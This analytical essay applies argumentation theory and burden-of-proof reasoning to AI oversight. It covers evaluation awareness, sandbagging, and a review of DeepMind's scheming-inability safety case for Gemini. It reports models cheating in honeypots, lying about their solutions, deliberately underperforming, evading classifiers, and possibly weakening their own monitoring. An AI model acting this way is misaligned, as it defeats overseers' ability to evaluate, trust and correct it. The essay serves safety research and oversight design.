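The grounded extension treats recorded objections cautiously but offers no protection against undiscovered ones. If nobody had learned that M can recognise tests or noticed the stopped log, argument A would have no attackers and Dung's labelling would mark it "in". A default rule would also apply, because nothing known would contradict its justification. Both systems let an overseer presume there is no exception because none is known. That is reasonable if the overseer would probably have noticed an exception. A glance around a room is good evidence that it contains no elephant, but poor evidence that it contains no fleas. The dispute over M is about whether an overseer would probably have noticed a hidden tendency to misbehave.

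### What silence is worth

Suppose investigators have looked for evidence that M would behave badly in use and have found none. The weight of their silence depends on a likelihood ratio, the same ratio that appears inside Good's confirmation measure:

P(silence | M is safe) / P(silence | M is unsafe)

For simplicity, we assume that investigators never find anything against a safe model, so the ratio's numerator is 1. The overseer starts 80% confident that M is safe. The two values for an unsafe model are invented.

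| Chance of silence if M is unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 80% | 97.6% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 80% | 81.6% |

In both rows, the overseer has found no counter-evidence. This lowers the estimated risk from 20% to 2.4% in the first row, but only to 18.4% in the second. A default rule gives the same conclusion in both cases, so somebody has to estimate separately how likely it is that no counter-evidence would appear even if the model were unsafe.

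More searching helps only if the searches can fail for different reasons. If 22 independent searches each have a 0.9 chance of missing an unsafe model, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.1. But if M recognises every search as a test and behaves well for that reason, all 22 fail together, and the overseer's confidence that M is safe is still 81.6%.

### Measurements of test awareness

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore treats recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it as separate things to measure. If a model acts on recognising a test, the absence of any mention of the test is no longer useful evidence. Acting on the recognition is also the hardest of the three to measure.

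The newest figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed the transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools had linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because an overseer can't tell from the 43% alone how strong the evidence from a clean audit is.

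A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tried to measure the effect by giving Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task that offers an opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

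If the runs are independent, a model that cheats 34% of the time has a 1.6% chance of a clean record over ten runs. If it cheats 7% of the time, the chance is 48%. One sentence in the prompt made a clean record about thirty times as likely for the same model. The result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model about a test is also different from letting it work out that there is one.

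The rest of the post is a warning about clean records in general. Across a whole benchmark of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, and the next best model, Opus 5.5, in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, and gave false accounts of some of its solutions. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, although an overseer who saw only the honeypot results would have thought it cheated a third as often.

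A model's ability to spot tests is easier to measure than the effect of that ability on its behaviour. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The transcripts of real use came from public sources, so the scores might differ on a company's own traffic. Li and colleagues also measured what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted.

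Reviewers usually won't see a model mention that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models. At the best layer of each model, linear probes (simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity) separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's reading on a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate of visible awareness was below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found an extremely low rate, and suggests that models are sometimes aware without revealing it.

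How often reviewers find test awareness also depends on whether they read the model's raw reasoning or a summary of it. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a judge found clear test awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's raw reasoning but 2.6% of the summaries.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, checked whether models can behave differently in tests even when their reasoning doesn't mention testing. They trained coding models to add a harmless kind of annotation more often in tests than in real use. When they removed every detectable mention of testing from the main model's reasoning, it still used the annotation 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model the gap was 65 points. A reviewer therefore can't conclude that a model behaves the same in both settings just because its reasoning doesn't mention testing. The experiment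 doesn't show how common such habits are, since the researchers trained this one in.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to suspicion that a scenario was fake, and the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes this result in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* and asks, if 20% of runs show awareness, how far anyone can trust the other 80%. Anthropic faced that question with Claude Haiku 4.5 and chose not to publish full results from one set of tests. The company said it expected high awareness of being tested even where the model did not mention it (quoted in Willison, 2025). In 2026 an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model for a similar reason, according to Heidari and colleagues.

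However, a model doesn't always behave better when it recognises a test. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's Gemini behaved worse in some tests it recognised, because it interpreted them as tests of strategic skill. A bad result in a recognised test may therefore be as unrepresentative as a good one, although unrepresentative good results are the greater concern when deciding whether to approve a model.

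### Underperforming on purpose

There is much less evidence that models underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues (2024) gave models multiplication problems along with documents that supplied a reason to do well or badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right in the first case and 34% in the second. The experiment showed that a model of that generation could underperform when it had a reason to, but not that it does so in ordinary ability tests.

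Nobody has reported a comparable rate for the newest models in use. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found no instances of sandbagging. How reassuring this is depends again on how often the monitoring would catch sandbagging if it occurred. Failing a task on purpose may leave the same record as being unable to do it, so the chance that the monitoring would miss a case could be closer to 0.9 than to 0.1. A developer could estimate this chance by training some models to underperform and counting how many the monitors miss, although these models may be easier to catch than one that learned to sandbag by itself.

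### Moving a condition from presumption to proof

The earlier default rule for argument A presumed that M was not test-aware, by placing that condition in the justification:

Passed : Good and not Aware / Good

An overseer who doubts that awareness would show can move the condition to the prerequisite, where somebody has to establish it:

Passed and not Aware : Good / Good

| What the overseer knows | Condition presumed | Condition proved |
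|---|---|---|
| Nothing about awareness | Good | No verdict |
| M is test-aware | No verdict | No verdict |
| M is not test-aware | Good | Good |

The rules differ only when nobody knows whether the model is aware, and a model that successfully conceals its awareness keeps the overseer from knowing. Under the second rule, the model gains nothing by hiding its awareness, which meets the third requirement for oversight.

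An overseer can get the same three results by keeping the old rule and adding a default that frontier models are test-aware unless someone shows otherwise. In Dung's system, the overseer can do this by including argument B in every case, so that A is rejected until the developer produces something like E.

Given the measurements above, few developers of frontier models could honestly show "not Aware". A better prerequisite is that M behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave this way. A developer could meet this condition even if M recognised every test.

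Requiring developers to prove the condition, instead of presuming it, leaves more safe models without approval. Suppose that 80 of 100 models are safe, and that investigators find nothing against the safe ones or against 18 of the 20 unsafe ones. If the overseer presumes the condition, it approves 98 models, 18 of them unsafe. Now suppose that the overseer requires proof, that developers can provide it for half the safe models, and that 2 of the 18 unsafe ones also pass. The overseer then approves 42 models, 2 of them unsafe. The stricter rule blocks 16 more unsafe models but also 40 more safe ones, so it is better only if a wrong approval does more than two and a half times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That is probably true for a model that a company might publish irreversibly, but it may not be for one that drafts emails under supervision.

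Only the conditions whose failure M or its developer could hide need to be moved. Coverage isn't one of them. If the tests contained no Portuguese, anyone who reads the list of tasks can see that, so the overseer can safely presume coverage until a reader objects.

Proving the condition also depends on presumptions. If the developer uses disguised tests, the overseer has to presume that M didn't see through the disguise. If the developer asks M whether it can tell tests from real use, the overseer has to presume that M answers honestly, and Li and colleagues say that no one, including them, had tested that assumption. Probes don't require an honest answer, but *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that they respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks. Heidari and colleagues compared benchmark questions with ordinary chats, so their probe results may partly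 reflect this difference in format.

We could also turn each of these presumptions into a prerequisite, but the process would never end. A sensible place to stop is at a presumption whose failure we would probably notice, or whose failure has nothing to do with M's ability to hide counter-evidence. For example, we can presume that Li's team reported the number of its transcripts accurately, because other researchers can download the dataset and count them.

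### Who has to show what

Courts must decide cases even when the evidence is inconclusive, and they do so by assigning burdens of proof. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the issue stays unsettled. The burden of production is lighter, and requires a party to offer some evidence before the court will consider an issue. Different parties can bear these two burdens. In many common-law countries, for example, a defendant who claims self-defence must point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt.

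In default logic, the critic bears the burden of production for a condition in the justification and must supply a fact that blocks the rule, while the developer bears the burden for a condition in the prerequisite. A compromise modelled on the self-defence arrangement would require critics to offer some evidence that M may be test-aware, and the developer would then have to prove that it makes no difference. For a frontier model, critics could meet this requirement by citing the published measurements, so the compromise would soon have the same effect as the stricter rule. The developer of a simple sepsis system would still not have to disprove a worry that nobody has grounds for.

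Gordon, Prakken and Walton built such choices into a formal system in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (2007). Whoever makes an argument sorts its premises into three types. An ordinary premise needs support from the start, an assumption holds until someone questions it, and an exception counts only if the opponent establishes it. Each disputed statement also has its own standard of proof, so an overseer could require more evidence for the claim that M behaves the same when unobserved than for the claim that the graders were competent. People still choose the types and standards, so reviewers should check whether a developer has shifted the burden to critics by classifying test awareness as an exception.

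If a party to a court case destroys evidence, a judge may let the jury infer that it was unfavourable to that party. For lost electronic records, American federal courts allow this only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Under that rule, argument D, that a software fault stopped the log, would defeat the inference. An overseer can be stricter than a court, because refusing approval doesn't punish anyone for misconduct. Whatever stopped the log, the missing hours are not evidence that M behaved well.

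### When a party gains by withholding an argument

Iyad Rahwan and Kate Larson modeled the temptation to withhold arguments in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (2008). Each party knows some arguments and chooses which to submit. A judge pools the submissions and accepts the grounded extension, and each party wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible. They proved that if no party's own arguments undermine one another, no party can gain by withholding, whatever the others submit. One argument can undermine another by attacking it directly or through a chain with an odd number of attacks.

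Suppose M's developer holds A, D and E. E helps A through a chain of two attacks, because E attacks B and B attacks A. D helps A in the same way, by attacking C. The developer therefore has no reason to withhold any of the three. Now suppose the developer also knows F, "M recognised the disguised tests." F attacks E, so it undermines A through a chain of three attacks. If the developer submits everything, F defeats E, which leaves B to defeat A, and the judge accepts only D and F from the developer's side. If the developer withholds F, the judge accepts A, D and E.

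The theorem therefore guarantees openness only from parties who know nothing that damages their own case, and an overseer has least to fear from them. It also assumes, optimistically, that parties can withhold arguments but can't invent them, and that everyone agrees about which arguments attack which. Because submissions are pooled, a developer gains nothing by hiding F if someone else can submit it. In practice, giving outsiders access to the raw results of the disguised tests would therefore encourage honesty more than any choice of extension.

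M might be one of the parties that can submit counter-evidence, since it may be the only source of information about what it did while the log was off. No one else could then supply that information, so the overseer needs records that M can't edit.

### The case for presuming good behaviour

Many people who work closely with current models think the presumption is reasonable for now. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, it acknowledged that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but reported "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 found no new concerning alignment properties. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls test awareness the blind spot of any behavioural instrument, but also cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models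 behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

Real use also provides a great deal of evidence. Anthropic's September report describes some misconduct by Mythos 5.1, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and says that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. Some alarming behaviour turns out to be innocent. Shah and Farquhar, who work on safety at Google DeepMind, describe apparent self-preservation that their colleagues traced to ambiguous instructions.

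Their best argument concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A model can do easy tasks without writing anything relevant, but it needs written reasoning for hard ones, and the most worrying kinds of sabotage are hard. Signs of sabotage should therefore appear in the text. Their team tested this and found that models struggle to evade monitors when the task requires written reasoning. If they are right, the probability that a model engaged in complicated sabotage would show no sign of it in its chain of thought is nearer 0.1 than 0.9, so the absence of signs is good evidence against such sabotage.

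This is a strong reply for long, difficult schemes if reviewers see the raw reasoning. It is weaker for simple acts such as switching off a log. It also depends on models continuing to reason in readable text, and Shah and Farquhar are preparing for the possibility that models stop doing so.

Anthropic's own confidence has been falling. In spring 2026 it judged the risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. By September it had changed its rating from very low to low. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, tentatively agrees with "low" for the latest model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz warned in an earlier review, *Claude Opus 4.8*, that the lack of a disaster so far is only modest evidence about a risk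 that keeps rising. That seems the right way to treat the record of real use. The record supports leaving today's models running in the jobs they already do, but it provides little evidence about a more capable successor with wider access.

### Evidence from outside the tests

The most useful new evidence would come from a source that fails for different reasons than the tests do. Suppose an unsafe M has a 0.9 chance of passing the tests undetected and a 0.3 chance of passing another check. If the two are independent, it has a 0.27 chance of passing both, and finding no problem with either raises the overseer's confidence from 80% to 93.7%. If every unsafe model that passes the tests also passes the other check, the second result adds nothing.

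Evaluators can build honeypots from real situations that a model has encountered in deployment, so that it has fewer clues that they are tests. Shah and Farquhar describe a set of such honeypots and say that it may catch early schemers but probably not very competent ones. Evaluators can also keep logs on a machine that the model can't reach.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, offers evidence that doesn't rely on the model's words or conduct. The work on Sonnet 4.5 is the best-known success. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind counts it among his most influential case studies in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic has since trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and says such techniques make unsafe behaviour easier to detect.

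DeepMind's researchers largely gave up on sparse autoencoders, a once popular tool for splitting a network's activity into recognisable features, after mostly negative results on practical tasks. Shah and Farquhar also think that an evaluation robust to a deceptive model would be hugely important but looks very intractable. Without one, nobody can say how often a deception detector would miss a deceptive model, so an overseer can't tell how much the absence of an alarm means. An alarm is easier to use, because it gives the overseer a reason to withhold approval from M and investigate, even though the absence of an alarm would not be enough to justify approval.

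## Can reviewers find the defeaters that matter?

All the systems described so far evaluate only the objections people enter, so finding objections matters at least as much as choosing a system. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a good test of how well people find objections, because the company published its own list of defeaters and an outside team then looked for more.

### DeepMind's argument

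Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the case in 2025. Its top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, that is, even if it had goals its developers did not intend. The team argued that Gemini lacks the abilities it would need to do severe harm by scheming while it works inside the company. They did not try to show that it has good goals, which would be much harder.

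The argument, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes it, has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Write H for "the model can cause severe harm", S for "it has the stealth" and A for "it has the awareness". The argument is then:

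H → (S and A); not-S or not-A; therefore not-H.

This argument is deductively valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the branches. The support for each branch is defeasible. For the first branch, Phuong's team cited other researchers on the need for situational awareness, and supported the need for stealth by comparing the model to an employee. They argued that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people.

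For the second branch, DeepMind ran five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The outside reviewers thought only two of the stealth results gave DeepMind's claim much support.

| Stealth evaluation | What the model has to do | Result, and what the reviewers made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Do something subversive, then remove the traces | Weak performance; useful evidence |
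| Classifier evasion | Phrase prohibited content so that a monitor misses it | Weak performance; useful evidence |
| Strategic rule-breaking | Break rules covertly over a long task | Poor performance, but bad planning could explain it |
| Oversight pattern | Take advantage of a pattern in the oversight | Weak evidence against DeepMind's claim |
| Decision sabotage | Steer a person's decision unnoticed | Models succeeded 35–56% of the time; weak evidence against the claim |

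In nine of the eleven situational-awareness tasks, the model can finish its job only if it realises that it has to change a configuration file. In the other two, it has to repair a broken tool or find information in logs. Gemini did not do these things reliably. The reviewers count the eleven tasks as about three distinct tests.

Phuong's team also published ways in which their argument could fail. Five concern oversight:

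- The model might be so good at coding or hacking that people cannot follow what it does.
- It might act too fast for anyone to stop it.
- It might have more opportunities to do harm than a person has, and so need less stealth.
- People might oversee models less strictly than staff, especially if a model writes more code than they can read.
- Commercial pressure might weaken the oversight.

The other defeaters concern the evaluations. Either set of tasks might be too hard or too specific to reveal what the model could do at work. Poor results on either set might come from weak prompting, deliberate underperformance or test awareness. DeepMind had also compared the model with only a few people. Phuong's team thought these defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future, by which they meant Gemini's immediate successors over about four months.

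### Four person-months of review

Six people, led by Stephen Barrett, each spent about a day a week for three months on the external review. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. Then they used Assurance 2.0 to check the argument step by step, modelled the system in use, worked out how it might cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote counter-cases. They tried throughout to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the confirmation bias of people who write a case for their own product.

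The reviewers spent much of their time working out what DeepMind was claiming. The paper did not define "severe harm", so they used their own definition: $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It also did not explain whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has some 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. The reviewers also had to guess what the assured system was. They modelled it as eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve its work. DeepMind's evaluations tested only the language model itself.

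Half of the 20 defeaters in their final list were ones that Phuong's team had already published. Two of the ten new ones challenge the word "both" in the first branch. A model with stealth but no situational awareness could do harm if somebody put the necessary information in its prompt. A model with awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. If either ability can be enough, DeepMind has to show that Gemini lacks them both:

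H → (S or A); not-S and not-A; therefore not-H.

Arguing that Gemini lacks both the stealth and the awareness is much harder than arguing that it lacks at least one. If assessors are 90% confident that it lacks each, and their doubts are independent, they can be 99% confident that it lacks at least one but only 81% confident that it lacks both. Even the 99% may be too high, because a model that underperformed on purpose could have done so in both sets of evaluations.

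The reviewers also looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight, and found two cases in which nobody needed stealth. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

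CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, since Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. But both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind's premise makes most sense as a claim about sabotage. Accidents are still some evidence about sabotage, because a deliberately faulty update could have got through the same gap and looked like a mistake. A third example, which the reviewers mention only in passing, may be the most relevant. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on unauthorised bets that its trader Jérôme Kerviel had deliberately hidden. He needed stealth, but probably not as much as the most skilled people have.

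### Three counter-cases

The first counter-case is that DeepMind's evaluations cannot show that the abilities are absent. Phuong's team acknowledged that a model might underperform deliberately but did nothing to rule it out. A model that failed to change the configuration file may not have understood its situation, or it may have understood and done nothing. Situational awareness may also build up over many sessions, but most of the tasks last only one. The reviewers add that engineers of systems that can cause severe harm typically aim for failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate through black-box testing.

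The second counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind did not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut it down. Many copies of a model, unlike employees, can make the same mistake at once. Reviewers also tire, ignore repeated alarms and come to trust software that is usually right. If the model helps to write the monitoring code, it could also weaken oversight of itself or its successors.

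In the third, the reviewers object that DeepMind offered evidence only about the product. In aviation and medicine, a company must also show that it controls changes, checks its own test equipment, employs competent people and gives someone the authority to stop a release. This is a fair criticism of a release decision, but a company could have excellent procedures and still not know whether its model schemes.

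For each body of evidence, the reviewers asked how much more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and does not reliably show the kind of awareness those tasks measure. They found weak support for the claims DeepMind needed, that Gemini lacks these abilities as they would matter in deployment. They gave no probabilities, because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found the exercise valuable for making them think, but its results were "not directly useful".

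Before the review began, Phuong explained what the top claim meant. The reviewers understood that its wording was deliberately broad, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. DeepMind could also comment on a draft near the end. A further defence of DeepMind is that its published safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one. A research paper does not need a full log of hazards, but DeepMind cited the case in Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, the public document describing the model, so readers could reasonably take it as part of the justification for release.

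The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and the evaluations, which gave them more to criticise than a company that published less would have. They thought the gaps reflected the state of the field.

### The case as an argumentation framework

The top of the case and its main objections can be written as eight arguments. Safe combines Need and Lack, so anything that attacks either of them also attacks Safe. A defender of the case could make the reply called Accident, though neither DeepMind nor the reviewers did.

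| Name | Argument | Attacks | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Severe harm needs two abilities and Gemini lacks at least one, so it cannot cause severe harm | none | none |
| Need | Oversight stops all but the most skilled people, so a model would need top human-level stealth | Outage | Rebutting |
| Lack | Gemini did badly in the evaluations, so it lacks at least one of the abilities | none | none |
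| Outage | CrowdStrike's faulty update got through ordinary checks, so severe harm does not require top human-level stealth | Need, Safe | Rebutting |
| Accident | The update was a mistake, which shows little about whether oversight stops sabotage | Outage | Undercutting |
| Volume | Models write more code than people can check, so oversight that works on people may not work on models | Need, Safe | Undercutting |
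| Sandbagging | Gemini may have underperformed on purpose | Lack, Safe | Undercutting |
| Tools | DeepMind tested the language model without the tools and memory it would have in use | Lack, Safe | Undercutting |

Nothing attacks Accident, Volume, Sandbagging or Tools, so all four are in. Accident puts Outage out. Volume puts Need out, Sandbagging and Tools both put Lack out, and all three put Safe out. The grounded extension is {Accident, Volume, Sandbagging, Tools}. No argument is undecided, so the preferred and stable extensions are the same set. Because Safe is out, an overseer who approves only when it is in would refuse.

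The objections that defeat Safe are all undercutting. The reviewers showed that DeepMind's reasons do not establish that Gemini is safe. They did not show that it is dangerous, and said explicitly that they were not trying to show that severe harm would occur. The labelling distinguishes a failure to establish safety from a demonstration of danger.

DeepMind itself had published Volume and Sandbagging. If we delete Outage, Accident and Tools, those two are still labelled in and Safe is still labelled out, so anyone could have reached this verdict on the day the paper appeared, without four person-months of review. DeepMind and the reviewers agreed that these objections existed but disagreed about how serious they were. Phuong's team apparently thought the risk acceptable for the near future, but did not estimate it or explain why anyone should accept it. The labels don't measure the risk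 either, so an overseer would need to ask DeepMind for an estimate.

The diagram also helps reviewers decide what to ask for. A proof that Gemini did not underperform would defeat Sandbagging, but Tools would still keep Lack out. DeepMind needs to answer Volume, Sandbagging and Tools before Safe can be in. Splitting Lack into one argument about stealth and another about awareness would not rescue the case. By DeepMind's logic either argument would be enough, but Sandbagging and Tools attack both.

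People had to supply everything else. They had to know about CrowdStrike and see that it bears on a claim about employees. They also had to notice that the evaluations covered one component of a larger system, which the paper did not point out. The attack from Accident to Outage depends on a judgement that mistakes are poor evidence about sabotage. If a reader disagreed and deleted that attack, Outage would be in, because Volume defeats Need, the only other argument against Outage, but Safe would still be out.

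People also have to decide what the top claim, Safe, covers, because no calculation can settle that. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a Google Cloud service. A colleague approves the change, and the new settings cause a cascading failure that cuts off payment processors, airlines and hospitals. The agent can cause this without stealth or situational awareness. The scenario is another attack on Safe if the claim covers every way a misaligned model could cause severe harm, as its wording suggests, but it is irrelevant if the claim covers only scheming, as most of the paper suggests.

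### Language models as critics

Four person-months is a long time to spend on one round of review when companies release models every few months, so researchers have tried to automate part of the search. An early study, *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024), asked GPT-3.5 to act as a safety analyst and find defeaters for one claim at a time. It used two safety cases for which experts had already listed defeaters, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a small drone's battery.

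The model fully matched more than half of the experts' 123 defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17. It also suggested five plausible defeaters that the drone's analysts had overlooked, including that the drone might use up its battery dodging birds. But some of its other suggestions, such as budget constraints, were redundant or far-fetched.

The misses are more worrying than you would expect from their number, because the model did badly at finding unstated assumptions. One claim about the collider relied on monitoring a 10 MHz signal. The experts asked whether that was the right signal, since a similar one could give a false reading, but the model did not question it. The Tools objection also depends on noticing an unstated assumption. Phuong's team tested a language model and drew a conclusion about a deployed system, and a critic who accepts that the two are the same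 will never raise the objection.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo with 22 questions about eliminative argumentation, the method that Goodenough and colleagues developed. Two experts rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. Most of the questions were like those in a student exam, such as naming the types of defeater or making up a claim and a rebuttal, so a model could answer them all correctly and still miss the flaws in a real safety case.

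Both studies used models that are now far out of date. Current models would probably produce longer and better lists, but an overseer with 200 possible objections also needs to know which ones matter. In the closest recent test of that ability, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026, *TASTE*) showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. They scored the models by agreement with experienced researchers, who had discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark contains only 92 pairs, on which the researchers felt strongly confident. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher.

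A score of 60% on 92 pairs is about 55 right answers. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so the result is only modest evidence that the model has any of the researchers' judgement.

There are reasons not to read too much into this. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and complained that Fable wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web. The researchers might also be wrong about which proposals are better. And choosing between research plans differs from judging whether an objection defeats a safety argument, where a critic can often point to a specific fact. Still, Baig and colleagues built the benchmark because evaluations of research ideas are hard to verify, and so are decisions about which doubts about M deserve a month of someone's time. For now, an overseer could reasonably use models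 to add objections to the list, but should not let them remove any.

### Keeping a record of each doubt

Reviewers can also lose track of defeaters after finding them. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, surveyed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for recording a defeater. Their card has six sections, covering what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when it arises, where it applies, and how people will monitor or mitigate it. It also has space for the remaining risk and for disagreements among reviewers.

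One of their examples concerns a drone that combines radar, an optical sensor and radio signals from other aircraft to avoid collisions. The defeater is that the sensors can disagree, which lowers the system's confidence and makes it alternate between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card lists partly hidden objects and radar clutter as possible causes. The proposed mitigation is to stop the optical sensor from pointing too close to the sun, which might help with glare but would do nothing about radar clutter. A reader can easily spot this gap because the cause and the remedy appear on the same page.

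The card's mitigation section was easy to fill in, however, and a hurried reader might assume that a completed card means the problem is solved. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which people record many minor defeaters and leave out or misclassify the serious ones. They have tried the cards on two case studies and published twelve more examples, but have not yet tested whether the cards help reviewers. A card for Sandbagging would at least have required DeepMind to record how severe the doubt was and what risk remained, which the reviewers looked for and could not find.

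In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues tried reusing DeepMind's argument, along with the earlier review of it, for an imagined company called RobotCorp. The company makes robots that work alongside people and wants a frontier coding agent to write their software. Barrett and colleagues withdrew the inherited premise about oversight and raised three challenges about timing to a claim that RobotCorp could take the agent down. People need time to respond after detecting a problem, the agent's abilities may grow in the meantime, and its code may already be in robots that customers have bought. The last challenge is obvious when the product is a factory robot, though it is easy to miss in a case about a coding agent inside an AI company.

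The study also recommends that decision-makers keep a list of what they do not understand and treat unease as a reason to look for a defeater. This can help with unstated assumptions, which people may sense before they can put them into words. The team role-played the scenario and did not test whether actual decision-makers would find more defeaters this way.

### Is formal notation worth the trouble?

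Some safety engineers think that formal systems add work without improving arguments. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon observes that computer scientists tend to associate formality with rigour. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program matches its specification, but he finds it unclear whether formalising a safety argument improves it, or improves it enough to justify the effort. Formal notation may even do harm by limiting the argument's readers to people who know formal logic. For example, an expert on the CrowdStrike outage who cannot read the argument will not point out that the outage is relevant to it.

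The DeepMind review gives Graydon some support. The six reviewers' pooled notes from their first, unstructured reading already included many of the faults they later described in detail. The reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work had found more of them. At the end, the team discovered that the structured phase had left a few of the early doubts undeveloped. One was that DeepMind treats scheming as an ability a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it partly. Some of the formal faults also mattered little to an overseer. For instance, the guidance that the reviewers followed discourages arguments with "or" in them, but DeepMind's "or" is logically valid, and whether harm needs both abilities is the more important question.

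The structured phase did lead the reviewers to compare the claims word by word. They noticed that DeepMind's abstract describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, while the diagram states that it "could not" cause severe harm at all. Informal review is also less reliable than its defenders may hope. Greenwell and colleagues had two reviewers examine each of three industrial safety cases. The reviewers found fallacies in all three, but differed considerably in which ones they noticed. Neither example settles the dispute, since no second team reviewed DeepMind's case without the notation.

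Much of the effort depends on the notation. The eight arguments above are in plain English, so a reader who has never studied logic can follow the attacks and check the labels by hand. Encoding the same case as default rules would take longer, and fewer readers could follow it. In either version, nearly all the work is the reading done beforehand.

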